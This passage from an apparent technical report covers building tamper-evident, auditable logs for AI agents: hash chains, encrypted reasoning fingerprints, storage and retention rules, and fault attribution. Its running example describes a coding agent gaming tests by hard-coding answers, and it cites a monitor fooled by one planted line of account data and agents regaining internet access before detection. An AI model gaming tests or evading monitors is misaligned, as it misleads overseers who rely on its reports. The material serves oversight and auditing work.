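AgentTrace's logs are append-only, so software can add entries but not change or remove them. This offers little protection if the agent can get around the rule. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examined four widely used agents that run on users' own computers. All four enforced file permissions at the same privilege level they used to process incoming text, so an attacker who took over an agent's process could plausibly reach a log stored on the same machine.

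*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses the three-surface schema but keeps the log in an isolated environment, where agents can send events but can't read or alter what is there. Preventing agents from reading the log is also useful, since an agent that could see a monitor's scores might learn what raises them. The paper assumes that this isolation holds and does not test it.

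### How a hash chain works

Isolation protects a log from the agent but not from the company's own staff. A hash chain makes their changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. For Ana's episode, with invented fingerprints, the chain grows like this:

1. The software writes "14:05, agent read the test file" and calculates the fingerprint 7c1e.
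2. It writes "14:07, agent edited the shipping-charge function", adds 7c1e, and calculates the fingerprint of both together, a90b.
3. It writes "14:08, 12 of 12 tests passed", adds a90b, and gets 52fd.
4. It sends 52fd to someone outside the company.

In general, each fingerprint depends on the current entry and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins the two pieces. If an employee later changes 14:07 to 13:07, the second fingerprint no longer matches a90b, the value in the third entry. The employee could recalculate every later fingerprint, but the chain would then no longer end in 52fd, which the outsider holds. Entries written since the last deposit don't have this protection, so frequent deposits are safer.

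*Agent Flight Recorder* stores fingerprints of its logs on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events in batches of 100. In tests on synthetic workloads, it detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry with no false alarms. The blockchain is mainly useful when two organisations have not agreed on a neutral party to hold the fingerprints. The paper considers a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits.

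The recorder also combines the fingerprints in each batch in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. A company can then prove that one event belongs to a batch of 100 by showing seven other fingerprints, without revealing any of the other 99 events.

### Proving that a text is unaltered without showing it

The chain can hold a fingerprint of the agent's reasoning while the text is stored encrypted elsewhere. An auditor can then confirm that the agent produced some reasoning at 14:06 without reading it. If a court later orders disclosure, an expert can calculate the fingerprint of the disclosed text and compare it with the one in the chain. A match shows that nobody has changed the text since the software recorded it.

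*Agent Flight Recorder* uses this method for tool arguments and results. It leaves out reasoning, but the method works for any text. Each event has its own decryption key, so a company can open three events out of a thousand for an auditor. But the software derives these keys from a batch key, so anyone who obtains the batch key, for example through a subpoena, can open every event in the batch.

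A plain hash of a short or predictable text does not keep that text private. Someone with a list of customers could hash each name and look for a match. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) therefore suggests keyed hashes, which nobody can calculate without a secret key.

This arrangement also lets the company delete text on schedule. If it destroys the reasoning after 90 days, for example, the chain can still be verified because it contains only the reasoning's fingerprint.

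A valid chain proves that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was true or complete. If an agent writes a false tool result into its transcript, the chain preserves the false result. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) showed that false data can also mislead a monitor. They tested one that flagged payments to any recipient who had not appeared in earlier account data. Adding a single line that looked like account data made the monitor pass 94% of the 403 payment runs it had flagged. When the monitor accepted only recipients returned by a lookup that the agent had actually made, the planted line never worked, and the monitor caught just as many attacks as before.

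The capture layer should take each result directly from the tool, rather than from the agent's account, and link it to the call that produced it.

### What recording costs in time

Nian and colleagues measured the delay added by Aegis, their program that intercepts each tool call, scans the arguments, applies the company's rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so a delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call would add less than 1% to an agent's running time.

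Scanning and checking probably account for most of this delay. *Agent Flight Recorder*, which only records, adds about 48 microseconds per event. Shah and Kathrotia report medians between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds, depending on the type of event. AlSayyad and colleagues call their overhead minimal but give no measurement.

False alarms may be a larger problem. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set but also flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, an episode with 1,000 harmless calls would be interrupted about 12 times. A company that only wants a record can log these calls without stopping them.

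### What recording costs in storage

Storage costs vary far more between fields. Suppose an episode contains a million tokens and 1,000 tool calls, and that the model represents each token in each layer as 8,192 numbers of two bytes. One layer's activations then take:

1,000,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 16 GB

At roughly four bytes per token, the text takes about 4 MB, so one layer's activations need about 4,000 times as much space.

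| Record of one episode | Size |
|---|---|
| 1,000 accountability entries of 512 bytes | 0.5 MB |
| One activation probe's score for every token | 2 MB |
| Full text | 4 MB |
| Activations of one layer | 16 GB |
| Activations of all layers in an 80-layer model | 1.3 TB |

A company that runs 10,000 such episodes a day and keeps the logs for 90 days needs 3.6 TB for the text, which fits on a single hard drive. Storing one layer's activations for the same episodes would take almost 15,000 TB.

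An agent's software sends the model its whole context again at each call, so logging every call in full can save the same text many times. If the context averages 100,000 tokens, saving it in full 1,000 times takes 400 MB instead of 4 MB. The capture layer can avoid this by saving each piece of text once and listing the fingerprints of the pieces that went into each call. Agents that work from screenshots need more storage. Shah and Kathrotia estimate hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes for a run with a thousand events.

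Text logs take little storage, but reviewing them takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this work by using simple rules to choose which actions an AI auditor examined. The auditor used 69% fewer tokens than when it examined every action, but the share of unsafe runs it caught fell from 81.5% to 72.8%. False alarms also fell, from 11.8% to 5.9% of safe runs. In two of the missed runs, the log identified what the agent clicked in the browser only by an element number, so the rules had no description of it to check. The company should still record the actions its rules skip, so that better rules can find them later.

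### Why research transcripts can fail as legal records

A safety team's transcripts may look complete and still lack what an auditor needs. Kekatos and colleagues examined three collections that researchers use to study attacks on agents:

| | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 6,899 | 483 | 571 |
| Records with an explicit approval | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Records with real timestamps | 0 | 0 | 0 |

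A program checked the recorded actions against rules such as "a destructive action needs an earlier approval". On AgentDojo, the rules caught 70.1% of successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Without approvals in the record, the program could not distinguish a payment the user had authorised from one an attacker had requested. It also could not check rules with a time limit, such as one requiring consent within the past 24 hours.

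An accountability log should record each approval as a separate event, linked to the exact action it covers. In τ-Bench, where agents serve simulated customers, 52.5% of 1,980 transcripts contain the customer's permission before the agent changes a record, but only as part of the ordinary conversation. An approval field would not have helped in AgentDojo, where the user writes one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything.

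Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source, an approval ID, a session ID, the state before, the state after, and how much to trust the source. Adding these fields to research transcripts would make them much better legal records. The fields don't include the model's reasoning or version, so they would not be enough for a safety team.

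### Finding the step that went wrong

Auditors and safety researchers both want to know where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by groups of AI agents. For each run, experts marked the agent responsible and the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best initial methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. The task is also hard for people, as the three experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

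The 14.2% figure is now out of date. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 52.7% on the same runs, using a method that maps which steps used the results of earlier ones and traces an error back to its source. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films and another agent overlooked an entry in it, so the error was in reading the table, not in the search. Newer models account for only part of the gain, because the original methods scored between 14.7% and 37.5% with the three models used in *DeFA*.

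Better records may help at least as much as better readers. Shah and Kathrotia record what happens whenever an agent's software moves information, for example when it puts a web page into the prompt, shortens old text into a summary or saves a note to memory. They planted faults in 120 simulated runs and tried to trace each one to the step that caused it:

| Record | Faults traced to the right step |
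|---|---|
| Standard OpenTelemetry fields for AI agents | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
| Their full record | 98.3% |
| The same, without links from each piece of text to its sources | 48.3% |
| The same, without approvals and links between saved states | 65.0% |

The researchers chose both the faults and the fields, so 98.3% is far too optimistic for real failures. The lower rows are more informative. Tracing the faults required both source links, which matter most to someone reconstructing how an agent reached a decision, and approvals, which matter most to someone assigning responsibility. This is the best available argument against keeping two logging systems whose records can't be joined.

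Much less is possible without logs. The hidden signal that Nian and colleagues tested in each agent's text can help show who wrote what, but only if the company added it beforehand. After the researchers stripped out every agent's identity, they used the signal to attribute 21.5% to 24.5% of cases at the level of whole agents, compared with at most 4.2% using other methods. Even the higher rate is too low to hold anyone responsible.

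### Measuring whether a log is good enough

A company can check its log for gaps before it needs the evidence. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a measure called reconstructability. It covers eight properties of a decision: the action, the permission, what the monitor saw, the policy in force, who was responsible, whether a replay is possible, whether the evidence is sufficient for the claim, and whether the agent showed signs of recognising a test. The score for each property is:

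r = required items present in the log / all required items

For example, a full permission score requires the log to record the requested action, the decision to allow it, the rule behind that decision and the person under whose authority it was made. If Ana's log contains the action and her name but not the decision or the rule, its permission score is 0.5.

A claim is only as strong as the weakest log property it depends on. If the log has a perfect score for actions and zero for replay, it can fully support the claim that the agent edited the function, but not a claim about what the agent would have done under other conditions. Averaging the scores would hide this difference.

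The software that Solozobov released is simpler than this and averages twelve checks, each scored 1, 0.5 or 0. Four example records scored between 0.458 and 0.833, and none met the conditions for a replay. Two real records both scored 0.458 although they lacked different things, and a synthetic example scored highest. The demonstration used very few records and the scores may not prove useful, but the checklist is useful regardless.

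The software also checks whether a named monitor scored each step that used a risky tool. In July 2026, such a check could have revealed that OpenAI's misalignment monitor was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Answering different questions from one history

Shared records are useful only if people can find what they need in them. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. Which parts of the agent's history are relevant to that action depends on the auditor's question. An auditor who asks why the agent was allowed to cancel needs the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while one who asks where the reservation number came from needs the customer's original request.

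The researchers wrote 1,396 such questions about the policy behind an action, the origin of a value, the spread of an error and the source of unsafe behaviour. Their system uses three small models to rank the earlier steps by relevance to the question, and a larger model to decide when the three disagree. It found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best leading model alone.

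These results support keeping one history for several kinds of reader. But the system is wrong more than a third of the time, so an auditor should treat its answers as leads to check against the log. It also traces only what is visible in the history, so it can show which instruction preceded an edit but not whether that instruction caused it.

### What to keep, and for how long

How long to keep a field should depend mainly on whether anyone can recreate it, how much space it takes and how much it reveals about people. This gives the following rules:

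| Rule | Fields | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep always, for years | Actions, approvals, times, versions, fingerprints, and monitor and probe scores | Small, and impossible to recreate |
| Keep always, for months | Instructions, reasoning and tool outputs | Impossible to recreate, but often private |
| Keep a random sample for longer | Full text and starting files of uneventful episodes | Comparisons need ordinary episodes |
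| Keep only after an alert | Activations, and full copies of the environment | Very large |

The developer can wait for an alert before saving activations, because it can recompute them from the stored text. The environment can't be reconstructed that way, so the company needs to keep a temporary copy of it and delete the copy if no alert comes. It has to keep the copy for longer than detection usually takes. OpenAI's agents regained internet access 11 days before the alert that exposed them, so a copy kept for only a week would have missed the start of the incident.

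The software should choose the random sample when an episode starts, before anyone knows how it will end. Sampling a fixed percentage of episodes can leave too few from rare tasks. A better target is a minimum number of episodes for each model version and type of task, since distinguishing a 5% rate of misbehaviour from a 1% rate takes about 290 episodes of each version.

These periods are defaults. A legal duty to keep evidence overrides them, and data protection law may require shorter ones.

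### Ana's episode in the shared system

The hard-coded tests from Ana's episode show how this works in practice. The details and periods are invented.

| Field | Entry | Who may read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | Episode 4127, step 38, 3 March, 14:07:22 UTC | Anyone with access to a store | 3 years |
| Versions | Agent 2.3, with the exact model, instructions and tools | Auditors, safety team | 3 years |
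| Authority | Ana requested the change; the agent may edit the project | Managers, auditors | 3 years |
| Approval | Ana accepted this exact edit at 14:31 | Managers, auditors | 3 years |
| Operational surface | The edit to the shipping-charge function, in full | Managers, auditors, safety team | 3 years |
| Contextual surface | Test file read at 14:05; 12 of 12 tests passed at 14:08 | Auditors, safety team | 3 years |
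| Full instructions | Make the function faster and keep its results the same for every order | Safety team; auditors for a named event | 90 days |
| Cognitive surface | The tests cover only twelve orders, so a table of their answers will pass | Safety team; auditors for a named event | Text 90 days, fingerprint 3 years |
| Monitor score | 8 out of 10 for gaming the tests, with the monitor's version | Safety team | 3 years |
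| Activations | Recomputed after the alert | The model developer's safety team | Until the case closes |
| Experiments | New tests: 0 of 12 passed; reruns: copied answers in 8 of 10 | Safety team; others who need the case file | With the case file |

A score of 8 triggers an alert, so the company suspends the 90-day limit and investigates. Without an alert, if a customer complained after one month, an auditor could still request the instructions and reasoning. After six months, both would be gone. The auditor could still see the lookup table, Ana's approval and that the agent had read the test file, which is enough to correct the charge and trace responsibility. It would be much harder to tell whether the agent had misunderstood its task.

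If Ana's company rents the model and receives only a summary of the reasoning, the log should label it as a summary.

### Experiments are not records

The last row of Ana's table differs from the others because nothing in it happened during the episode. Reruns and new tests are experiments, and no arrangement of stores will produce their results automatically. Someone has to suspect a problem and decide what to test, and a good log gives them only a starting point.

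Applying an activation probe after the fact is also an experiment. The hash chain can prove that the probe read the right text, but not that the probe's score measures what its designers think it does. Even to label the "decisive step" in Who&When, experts had to imagine how the run would have continued without the mistake.

The shared system can still make experiments more trustworthy. Before the first rerun, Ana's safety team could write a plan that states which condition it will change, how many runs it will make and how it will count the results, and give a fingerprint of the plan to the outsider who holds the chain's fingerprints. An auditor could later check whether the team followed the plan and reported every run in it.
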